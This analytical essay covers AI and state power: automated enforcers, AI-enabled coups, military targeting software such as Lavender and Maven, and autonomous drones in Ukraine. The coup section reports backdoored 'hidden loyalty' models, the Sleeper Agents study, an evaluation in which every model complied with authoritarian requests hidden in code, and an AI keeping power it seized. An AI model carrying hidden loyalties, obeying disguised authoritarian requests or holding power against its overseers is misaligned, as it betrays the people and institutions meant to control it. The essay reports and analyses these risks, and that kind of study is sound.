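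Armies already have drones that can complete an attack on their own, but most police work is harder to automate. Officers search homes, separate suspects from crowds, and guard and question prisoners. A machine that can only kill can do none of this, but it could shoot into crowds, as Iran's forces did in January. Automated massacres therefore seem closer than automated policing, and they might be all that a ruler facing an uprising needs.

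Weber writes that China's surveillance state is corrupt, costly and labour-intensive, and that the Communist Party wants one staffed by AI-controlled drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. But nobody has yet built a robot that could take over the home visits that officials made in Xinjiang.

Even partial automation would help a ruler. If he needs only 5,000 enforcers instead of 200,000, he can choose the most loyal and pay them well, rather than recruit ordinary people, some of whom have relatives among the protesters. Some rulers have hired such forces without AI. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to the company of Erik Prince, an American security contractor, for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts, according to Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*.

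### Watching the enforcers, and depending on the engineers

AI could also make human enforcers more obedient by monitoring them. Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist who wrote an essay on the subject with Schneier, argues that a dictator promotes loyal people over competent ones because capable subordinates are best placed to overthrow him. Software that monitors officials might let him appoint capable people safely. It might also catch conspirators early, because officers planning a coup have to talk to one another.

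China has tried a version of this on its civil servants. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to drop it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was watching. The state evidently still needed their cooperation, and they had enough power to stop the system. A more determined leader might have kept it. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), Maria Nagawa argues that illiberal leaders can now identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. She draws on cases from democracies as well as autocracies, and she wants stronger legal protection for civil servants.

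Outright replacement has started with desk jobs. The head of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, has said that some of its presenters are computer-generated and that, unlike real ones, they "won't get arrested". Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. Gunitsky notes that in 2026 the United Arab Emirates' prime minister promised to hand half of the federal government's work to AI agents within two years. The last two are forecasts by politicians, and none of the three examples involves police or soldiers.

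Gunitsky objects mainly that automation leaves the ruler dependent on a smaller group whose work he cannot judge. He calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. The engineers who maintain a surveillance system decide which threats it flags and who sees the alerts. If they struck a deal with a rival, they could delay a warning by a few hours, and the ruler might never learn why it was late. Russia's treatment of its programmers suggests that rulers already see how much they need such people. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government gave them deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

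Many autocracies will also have to rent their systems from abroad. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the giant data centre central to the Emirates' AI plans. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A regime can reduce the risk of being cut off by running open-weight models on its own computers, but it would still need its own engineers.

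Automation also changes how a state can lose control of its forces. Soldiers each make their own decisions, even though they influence one another, while robots running the same program will all do the same thing. An intruder or a disloyal engineer who gets into the software may therefore be able to turn the whole force against the state at once.

### Coups with fewer people

The same mechanism threatens democracies, where soldiers and officials also restrain a leader who breaks the law. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not complied. The lawmakers voted the decree down within hours.

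Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what might happen if police and soldiers were no longer needed. They consider future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think a coup would most likely come from the head of an AI company, a head of state or military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three ways AI would make a coup easier.

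Institutions could build AI systems that obey a single leader. A president who replaced soldiers and civil servants with such systems, perhaps just to save money, would gradually need less cooperation from people. The law might still forbid an order, but the machines would carry it out. O'Keefe et al. (2025) call such systems "AI henchmen" and propose AI agents designed to obey the law. Present safeguards are weak. *The Dictatorship Eval* found that some leading models refused direct authoritarian requests, but every model tested complied when the tester hid the request in code.

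A second danger is that a model could have a hidden loyalty. A developer with access to its training could teach it to behave normally until it saw a particular signal, and then to serve that developer. If companies used the model to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them, and armies might eventually install one of those successors in their weapons. Part of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But nobody has shown that a model can secretly pass a loyalty on through several generations, which the more frightening versions of the scenario require.

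The third danger is that a few people could have the best models to themselves. AI that speeds up AI research could give one company a large advantage, and a small group inside it could use huge numbers of copies of its AI for planning and hacking. Exclusive access can begin with good motives. As Schneier recounts, in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That kept the model away from criminals, but it also meant that fewer people had access to a powerful tool. The lead that premise 5 recommends would increase the danger, because the further ahead a project is, the fewer outsiders have a system that could resist it.

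These arguments depend on AI that can do most of what soldiers and officials do, and the robots described above fall far short of that. AI may become capable enough at hacking and planning sooner, and a plotter with superhuman help in both might need fewer soldiers, even without replacing all of them.

Anyone who used AI to seize power would also have to trust it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that such a person couldn't easily use humans to keep the AI under control at the same time, so an AI with its own aims might keep the power it had seized. Davidson and colleagues want independent experts to audit AI systems for secret loyalties, and more people to have access to the most powerful systems. A dictator would have as much reason as a parliament to want such audits, but he would have to hire auditors from the small group of experts he feared.

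## How AI helps select military targets

Software already does much of the staff work of choosing what to bomb, though most of the robots that might replace soldiers have not been built yet. This targeting work provides the best evidence for premise 2, that AI strengthens armies, and nearly all of that evidence concerns Israel and the United States. Both countries say that their software only proposes targets and that people decide whether to strike, which would make these decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons.

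### From sensor to strike

Drones, satellites, radars and radio intercepts collect far more data than people can examine. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls that American forces often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. AI software lets an army use more of what it collects, but it can't fill in what the sensors missed, such as who lives in a house photographed from above.

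The next step is detection, in which a neural network trained on labelled pictures marks the objects in an image and assigns each one a type, such as truck or person. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress from the Pentagon's chief AI officer, describes analysts who used to spend sixteen-hour days watching drone video for the same purpose. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, a Spanish version of a Military Times article, cites specialists who say the American system identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Newer models may be more accurate.

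Even a correct detection can get the wrong people killed. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, the software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost an arm. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the attack was based on a mistake about who was in it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

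After detecting a vehicle in a video, the software might link it to a phone signal from the same place and an old intelligence report about the address. This saves analysts from switching between what Stanley calls "eight disconnected screens". But combining sources can also make weak evidence look strong. If three databases contain copies of the same mistaken report, an analyst may see three separate confirmations.

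The system then proposes a target and a way to hit it. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says the American system can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour and recommend a weapon for each. Errors enter at this step through the threshold someone sets for how much evidence a nomination requires.

Human approval is supposed to catch the mistakes from all these steps. It is also the hardest step to speed up without weakening it, since the obvious way to approve targets faster is to check them less. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that the way a system presents its recommendations can lead people to take them for granted, even if those people formally make the whole decision. Researchers call this automation bias. Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing similarly said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control,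 according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

After the strike, software can read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. But if an assessor records a dead man as a fighter because he was on the list, a mistaken strike will be recorded as a success, and a model trained on those records will learn from the false record.

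### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's Gospel system (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects to attack, while its Lavender system suggests people. The Conversation cites reports that Gospel could produce 100 bombing targets a day. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war.

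According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned what known members had in common and looked for the same features in everyone else. A 2021 book by the head of an Israeli intelligence unit had proposed such a machine, with useful features including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. The number of people flagged depended on where the army set the threshold, and peaked at about 37,000.

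Fortune (2024), summarising the investigation, gives Lavender's accuracy as 90 percent. Abraham's sources said this figure came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army approved the lists for general use. The figure was the share of flagged people who had links to Hamas, so it already accounts for the base rate. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly flagged.

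This is good performance compared with the search for rare dissidents. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 mistakes imply a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 600. The Israeli military also said Hamas had tens of thousands of fighters, which makes them much easier to find than ten plotters in a million. The list could still contain thousands of people who had nothing to do with the fighting. The true error rate may have been higher. One source complained that the training data counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, and a check that used the same loose definition would have missed those errors.

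Longreads (2024) quotes the investigation's claim that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 18 years at an hour per name, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

The army also reportedly relaxed its limits on civilian deaths. SiliconANGLE (2024) cites a source who told The Guardian they were allowed to kill 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranked target. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a flagged man returned home, often to his family. If the reports are right, the relaxed limits put more civilians at risk than Lavender's mistakes did. In 100 strikes on low-ranked targets, a 10 percent error rate would mean ten misidentified men, while a limit of 15 would permit up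 to 1,500 bystander deaths. Actual deaths could be fewer, but a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have lowered that maximum.

The Israeli military rejects most of this. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It says Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to research. It says its rules require the analyst to examine each suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. The rules also require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for every attack. In a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald, the military said that "if anything" the tools had reduced collateral damage.

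Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between rules and practice. An army can require independent examination while its officers, in the first weeks of a war, spend 20 seconds on each name. But a fixed allowance of 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each target in a whole class directly contradicts the statement, and outsiders can't resolve the disagreement without the strike records. Human Rights Watch (2024) criticised the tools for putting civilians at risk, but could not document when and where the military had used them.

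*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study comparing automation bias among cadets at the US Military Academy and the American public, calls the reports that reviews took only seconds "likely incorrect". According to the study, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders who chose the threshold bear more responsibility than hurried analysts, but the list still contains as many wrong names.

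### The Maven Smart System

The American programme began in 2017 as Project Maven, an attempt to use software to analyse drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over. The current Maven Smart System shows intelligence, friendly forces and possible targets on one screen. A commander can use it to choose a target, see which unit is best placed to hit it and order the attack. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses the system, and that the Pentagon is extending it to budgets and supply chains.

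It has grown quickly. Vincent (2025) reported more than 20,000 active users in May 2025, over twice as many as in January. Stanley testified a year later that there were over 50,000.

The system began using a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and have it rank them by strategic importance. The New York Times (2026) described a more limited role, reporting that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over the military use of its models and turned to OpenAI and other companies.

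Maven's biggest test so far was Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that daily use of the language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that the models process. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what the models were used for.

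Stanley told Congress that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and later in the same statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. These may be different measurements, but he defined neither, and he gave no figure for targets per analyst. The campaign's pace also depended on aircraft, munitions and target lists that existed before the war, so it isn't a clean measure of Maven's contribution. It is fair to conclude that Maven helped a large air force strike quickly, but not that it multiplied the force's output by any particular factor.

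Figures from Somalia allow a rough check on whether Maven made strikes safer for civilians. The US military introduced Maven's software there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the numbers that Shabibi used:

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
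| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, that change could easily be due to chance. President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before, which loosened the rules for strikes. The comparison can't show that Maven caused the deaths. But it does count against the claim that better detection automatically spares civilians, because commanders may use the same technology to strike more often.

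### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a pharmacy next door in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack on a base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's military.

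The building had once been part of that base. Air Force Times reported that satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had its own website. But American databases still listed the site as a military facility.

Accounts differ on whether AI helped choose the target. Klare mentions a preliminary assessment that somebody had added the school to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, but calls AI's role unclear. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who say the compound was probably on a list people had built over decades, and that military lawyers review such lists. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In all of these accounts, outdated information caused the error, so the case for human error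 is stronger, though the government has not published its investigation.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images or find a school's website. This is plausible, but The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform already contained alerts that the intelligence needed rechecking, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If that is true, a better warning system would have helped only if someone had been willing to delay the strike.

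The military has since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software now flags inconsistencies in the intelligence and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases by itself.

### How errors grow with the number of targets

If an army proposes N targets a day and a share q of them are wrong, it proposes N × q wrong targets a day. At a 10 percent error rate, that is 10 wrong targets out of 100, or 100 out of 1,000. This alone would make a faster campaign no worse per strike. The trouble is that the same reviewers have less time for each target. If a team has T minutes of reviewing time a day, each target gets

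t = T / N

Suppose ten officers each review targets for 12 hours a day, so that T is 7,200 minutes. Suppose also that the chance of missing an error halves with every 20 minutes spent on a target. The number of wrong targets that get through is then

W = N × q × 2^(−t/20)

| Targets proposed per day | Wrong targets at 10% | Review time per target | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 72 minutes | 0.8 |
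| 300 | 30 | 24 minutes | 13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7 minutes | 78 |

Ten times as many targets lead to more than 90 times as many mistaken approvals. The inputs are invented, and real reviewers may be faster or slower, but mistaken approvals will grow faster than targets whenever careful checking takes time. An army could avoid the problem by hiring reviewers in proportion to its targets, though it would then save much less labour. It could also improve the software. If the error rate fell to 1 percent, 1,000 targets a day would lead to about eight mistaken approvals instead of 78.

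The formula also works only if a reviewer can find the error by looking longer. In Minab, an officer who spent an hour on the same outdated record might still have approved the target. A short check against a different source, such as a recent photograph, would have been more useful. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would require commanders to do a similar check, verifying AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI.

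### Why the best evidence comes from democracies

The Gothenburg researchers class both Israel and the United States as electoral democracies. This seems to count against premise 3, that autocracies will gain more from AI. One possible explanation is that these two armies are ahead, but there are two others.

Outsiders know more about Israeli and American targeting systems partly because both countries have been at war. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it could have an excellent targeting system without any wartime record for outsiders to study. Open societies also reveal more. Outsiders know about Lavender because Israeli officers talked to an Israeli journalist. A Chinese or Russian officer who spoke to a journalist that way would probably go to prison. Outsiders know about Maven because a Pentagon official testified to Congress, officials leaked details of an investigation,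 and groups such as Airwars count the dead. More than 120 House Democrats also asked the Pentagon in writing whether AI had selected the school in Minab as a target.

A lack of reports about AI targeting systems in an autocracy is therefore weak evidence that it has none. If outsiders would hear about only one in ten such systems in a closed state, hearing nothing should lower the odds that it has one by a tenth. The claims that do circulate are also weak evidence. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want to replace humans in the decision to strike. He was describing weapons he believes they are developing, not a system anybody has seen select targets in a war.

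Transparency is limited in democracies too. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. More than 120 days after the Minab strike, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that there was still no final accounting of it.

Some of the American advantage is surely real. Few armies have spent nine years developing a system like Maven, and none has publicly shown one working at the pace of the Iran campaign. But that campaign is weak evidence of how Maven would perform in a war with China, which could do far more than Iran to jam sensors, plant decoys and attack computers. Even Iran hit commercial data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in the first days of the war, according to Stanley. A speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), said cutting the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Palantir sells Maven, and neither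 the company nor the Pentagon would comment on how well it had performed in Iran.

Qi expects voters and political opponents to restrain democratic leaders, and the record offers more evidence on this point. In Gaza and Iran, two democracies used AI to select targets on a huge scale, and most of the known scrutiny came after people had died. That scrutiny led to changes to Maven within months, and an autocracy might have made none. But scrutiny did not keep either government from using the technology in the first place.

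## Autonomous drones and which armies can field them

When a drone loses its radio link, no one can approve what it does next. Jamming constantly cuts these links in Ukraine, so both armies have automated some of the pilot's work on board the drone. Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small and which a pilot steers into a target while watching live video. The war tests premise 2, that AI strengthens armies, against an enemy that can fight back. It also bears on premise 3, because very different armies are now trying to adopt the same cheap weapon.

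### What the drone does for itself

Satellite navigation often fails first, since the signals are weak and easy to jam. A drone can navigate with a camera instead. One method, visual odometry, compares each video frame with the last to estimate how far the drone has moved. Its errors add up, so a drone that misjudges distance by 2 percent could be 4 km off after flying 200 km. Terrain matching corrects this drift. As Ukraine's defence ministry explains in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), the software compares the roads, rivers and contours below with stored satellite images to locate the drone. Fresh snow can cause errors if the developers didn't train the software on winter landscapes.

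Jamming does most harm in the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target from outside the jammer's range, and software then steers the drone without the radio link by finding the same patch of pixels in each new frame and keeping it centred. This also avoids the link's delay, which can be two or three seconds. In that time a truck at 64 km/h travels 36 to 53 metres, so a pilot aiming at the picture on the screen would miss it.

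Joanna Kakissis watched a test flight of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving, waited for the drone to lock on, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. The drone's maker, The Fourth Law, designed the computer to take over for the last 500 metres, and dozens of Ukrainian units use the model.

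Choosing a target is harder than following one. The drone relies on the same kind of object detection as Maven, and it or its pilot acts on detections that score above a threshold. CSIS reports that the distance at which this works grew from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat and 2 km in ideal conditions. Beyond that, the target may be only a few pixels wide. *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (Euromaidan Press, April 2026) cites an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces who said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots spotted. The head of a German company told the same reporters that the company's model identified Russian vehicles with over 80 percent certainty, which describes the model's confidence rather than how often it is right.

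Russian crews have responded by painting white zebra stripes on trucks so that they look less like the trucks in the training pictures. Developers can photograph the striped trucks and retrain the model, and the crews then need a new pattern.

In a true swarm, drones would share what they see and divide up the targets without a pilot for each. CSIS found only small-scale experiments in early 2025. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that one Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones. One scouted, and the other two decided between themselves when to drop their bombs on a target that people had chosen. These drones did coordinate, but on a far smaller scale than a swarm of hundreds.

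### How much of this is autonomous

| Function | What the software does | Who chooses the target | Use in the war by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Matches the view below to a stored map | A person | Short and long flights |
| Terminal guidance | Follows a marked target through jamming | A person | Widespread in Ukraine, growing in Russia |
| Target recognition | Finds and labels vehicles | Usually a person, from the software's suggestions | Tens of thousands of drones supplied to Ukraine |
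| Swarming | Divides the work among several drones | A person | Small groups |

A drone that locks onto a car its pilot has marked is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. The disputed case is the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy, the company of Eric Schmidt, who chaired the American AI commission of 2021. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps, which uses the Hornet, said it can recognise a type of target and attack it "without the involvement of the operator", but that the corps' policy is to leave the decision to a person. Without that policy, the corps could use the Hornets it already has as autonomous weapons.

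A Euromaidan Press headline says killer robots don't exist yet, but one developer interviewed for the article said both sides already had the capability and seldom used it. Much of the disagreement is about whether a weapon counts as existing before an army can rely on it. There has been at least one reported use in combat. A New Scientist article relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) describes an experiment about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in which drones flew into a set area, lost contact with their operators and chose their own targets. The developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, said Ukrainians later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. No independent observer seems to have witnessed the experiment, and the army did not adopt the method widely.

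Russia may have gone further with at least one model. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published an analysis of a captured Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. Its computer was Chinese and used a module from the American company Nvidia. Ukrainian intelligence has a motive to stress Russian ruthlessness and Western parts in Russian weapons, though it had the wreckage to examine. In 2026 Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, still said that in the typical Russian system an operator picks the target and the drone then pursues it.

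Autonomous killing is therefore possible in this war, but documented cases are rare. Outsiders can't measure how often it happens, because a video of a strike looks the same whether or not a person approved it.

### What guidance is worth

According to the most-cited figures, from CSIS, drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for those without it. With it, an attack needs one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. The manufacturers sell the equipment, and units may save it for targets they expect to hit, so although the improvement is probably large, its exact size is uncertain.

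If each drone hits with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average. Suppose a plain drone costs c and a guidance module costs k, and the module raises the hit rate from p₀ to p₁. The module pays for itself when

(c + k) / p₁ < c / p₀

which means that

k < c (p₁/p₀ − 1)

If the module raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, an army should be willing to pay up to four times the price of the drone for it, or $2,000 for a $500 drone. The module is worth much less to highly skilled operators, who CSIS reports already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time. At 40 percent, it would be worth only about $440 for the same drone. The software therefore helps armies with many novices the most. Ukrainian soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

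In 2024 Ukraine ordered only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, out of nearly two million built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, and that this would increase killing power twelve-fold. The twelve-fold figure seems too high. If half of a fleet becomes three to four times as likely to hit, the whole fleet makes 2 to 2.5 times as many hits, so a twelve-fold gain would also require about five times as many drones.

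Ukraine's drone output grew fast, and by 2025 more than 500 companies there were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and engineers. The armed forces used over 200,000 a month. Molloy attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties to drones, but writes elsewhere in the study that artillery still causes the majority. Most of these drones had no AI, so the figures are evidence of the importance of cheap drones more than of autonomy.

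The clearest case for autonomy is Ukraine's 2026 campaign against Russian supply lines. A Hornet costs about $5,000 and can carry 5 kg of explosives for 200 km, according to TechRadar's *Ex-Google CEO is key to Ukraine's most formidable drone weapon to date*. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine fired over 10,000 of them in the three months to September and that, according to a defence source, most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. At TechRadar's price, those drones cost about $50 million. Some of the flights were far too long for an ordinary FPV link, though Azov fits satellite internet terminals to its Hornets so operators can stay in contact.

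*Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore institute, counts 130 such strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, a month when Russia lost more ground than it gained for the first time in years. It credits the drones with tilting the war in Ukraine's favour. They probably helped, but Ukraine was also hitting targets much further away, including at least 15 Russian oil refineries between January and May, by Molloy's count. Fuel shortages would slow an offensive however the drones found their targets.

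The commentary also calls AI-guided drones immune to jamming. That is roughly true of their final approach, but it matters less than it sounds because, by the Azov officer's estimate, electronic warfare makes up only about 10 percent of efforts to stop drones. Russia has also hung nets over roads far behind the front and posted men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical stretches. The officer said none of this was working well in June, but he expected the Russians to adapt, perhaps within a month or so. An advantage that short-lived can win a season's fighting, but it is hard to see how it could be decisive, leaving an enemy unable to resist.

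### Why dictatorships might adopt faster

An autocrat can order factories, universities and private companies to serve the army without winning over a legislature. He also faces fewer lawsuits and protests. Google left Project Maven because its employees objected, but engineers at a Chinese company probably could not force their employer out of a military contract.

China would also start with a manufacturing advantage. DJI, a Shenzhen company, has about 70 percent or more of the world market for commercial drones by the usual estimates, and Chinese companies dominate the supply of motors, batteries and cameras. Both sides in Ukraine depend on Chinese suppliers. An engineer told Molloy that Ukrainians bought their spools of optical fibre from China, "same as Russia". Beijing can already affect the war by deciding who may buy, and it has banned sales of some key drone parts to Ukraine.

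The argument that law holds democracies back is weaker. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits them if commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and most new systems must also pass a review by senior officials. In early 2025, Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Where its drones still need a person's approval, the reasons are often practical. Software that fails to spot tanks in open fields might also attack its own side's tanks, and authoritarian governments have as much reason to avoid that as democratic ones.

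### Why their armies might waste the weapons

*The Dictator's Army* (2015), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, explains why some authoritarian armies fight badly with good equipment. A ruler who fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty, limits realistic training, makes military decisions himself and stops units from sharing information. This makes it hard for officers to work together, whether to plot a coup or to fight a war. Saddam Hussein ran Iraq's army this way in the first years of its war with Iran, which began in 1980, and it performed poorly. When he came to fear defeat more than a coup, he gave some units better training and more freedom, and they won a series of battles in 1988.

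Talmadge's theory allows for dictatorships that fight well, such as North Vietnam. Its leaders had little fear of a coup, and its army was far more effective than most of South Vietnam's. On this theory, an autocrat's army can adopt drones well if he fears the enemy more than a coup by his own officers.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz examines what a new way of fighting requires of the army that adopts it. Some innovations require a lot of money, and some require an army to reorganise itself. Aircraft carriers require both, so very few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits and operates, and older groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it. Horowitz expects change to be easier for organisations that fund experiments and define their purpose broadly than for old ones with fixed habits.

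AI-guided drones are cheap by military standards, but an army has to reorganise considerably to use them. Azov's engineers extended the Hornet's range from 50 km to 250 km within their own unit, and tested the changes for about a month before using them in combat. The officer said every unit needs its own laboratory, because navigation or radio frequencies that work today may be useless in a month. If captains have to wait for permission from the capital, their changes will always be out of date by the time they are made.

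False reporting distorts surveillance data, and it also spoils targeting models if units report misses as hits to please their superiors. Ukraine gives units points for strikes they can prove on video, and units can exchange the points for equipment. Commanders may still pick targets that earn easy points, but the scheme gives them a reason to hand over the footage developers need.

One objection to Talmadge is that an autocrat who doesn't trust his officers to make decisions might trust software that his own technicians control, and that terminal guidance means he needs fewer talented pilots. But somebody near the front must still notice when the software stops working and have the authority to change it.

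### Russia's uneven record

Russia provides evidence for both sides of the argument. Its centralised system is good at mass production. Drones that trail a thin optical fibre cannot be jammed, and Molloy dates their first documented appearance to March 2024, on the Russian side. One Ukrainian company had built one in 2022 but found the cable too expensive, at $1,000 for 500 metres. Ukraine copied the Russian version within about a week, but Russia mass-produced them sooner. Russia has also mass-produced the Shahed, an attack drone designed in Iran. By Ukraine's count, Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones in July 2025 alone. Ukraine was intercepting 92 percent of Shahed-type drones in May 2026, but when Russia launches thousands, the remaining 8 percent can still wreck power stations.

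Russian commanders have also behaved much as Talmadge would expect. In September 2024 two of the country's best-known drone operators, call signs Ernest and Goodwin, died in an infantry assault near Pokrovsk. They had recorded a video accusing their commander of breaking up their drone unit and sending its specialists to the assault troops because they had crossed him. In November 2025 the chief of the general staff told Putin that Russian troops had taken Kupiansk, but three weeks later Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, filmed himself at the entrance to the city.

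Russia's answer to the first problem resembles Saddam's. In 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a centre with its own elite drone units, money and developers, which has become very good at hunting Ukrainian drone crews. In late 2025 Russia made its drone troops a separate branch of the armed forces. At least part of this authoritarian army learned because it had to.

Russia still lags behind Ukraine in data. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine has an advantage because Delta, its shared battlefield information system, gives AI a single source of data to learn from, while the Russians were still trying to build an equivalent. Command culture may partly explain the lag, but so could sanctions and the loss of programmers since 2022.

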